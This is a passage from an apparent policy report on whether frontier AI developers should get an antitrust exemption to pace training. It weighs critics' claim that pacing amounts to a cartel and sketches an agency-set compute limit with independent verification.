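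Other officials were more welcoming but did not offer an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under President Biden, said that antitrust law already allows legitimate work on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that *Professional Engineers* may bar the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. If that is right, guidance could make it easier to share warnings but could not make a compute cap lawful.

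### Whether pacing is a cartel

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains how the companies could profit. Racing is expensive, and pacing would let them spend less without fear that a more ambitious rival would overtake them. The magazine compares this to the 1930s, when the president of General Electric promoted industry associations that would keep prices high, and the government briefly let industries write their own codes. It adds that railway cartels wanted published rates so that members could not secretly undercut each other.

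The railway comparison is useful because a cartel needs verification as much as a safety agreement does. The earlier formula for when cheating is worthwhile would apply equally well to price fixing.

The claim about profits depends on costs. In the earlier example, a developer that paused for a year along with everyone else earned $6 billion less than if all had kept training, assuming its costs stayed at $54 billion. If the pause let it cut those costs by more than 11%, it would earn more by pausing. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts, so the savings might come slowly, but over several years the critics could well be right about profits.

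Supporters of pacing can reply that a limit may be necessary even if developers profit from it. Antitrust law relies on competition to serve customers, but customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Factories that compete on price may pollute more for the same reason. Governments set pollution limits themselves rather than letting factories agree on how much to produce. The comparison answers the objection to slowing down, but it also supports the critics' view that developers shouldn't set the pace.

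A design that met the objection would therefore have a public agency set the limit, after hearing from customers and startups as well as the leading developers. Every company would have the same limit, because quotas based on current size would preserve the leaders' positions, as cartel quotas do. The companies would make no agreements about prices, customers, pay or release dates, and an independent verifier would tell them only whether the others had complied. The limit would lapse after, say, six months unless the agency published reasons for renewing it.

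The agency would also have to deal with the savings. AI Futures Project's compute shares would help, because a company that had to devote 70% of its chips to outside customers could not create scarcity by leaving those chips idle. It might still charge more, so the agency should monitor what customers pay for models already on sale. If those prices rose while the cost of running the models fell, the developers would need to explain why.
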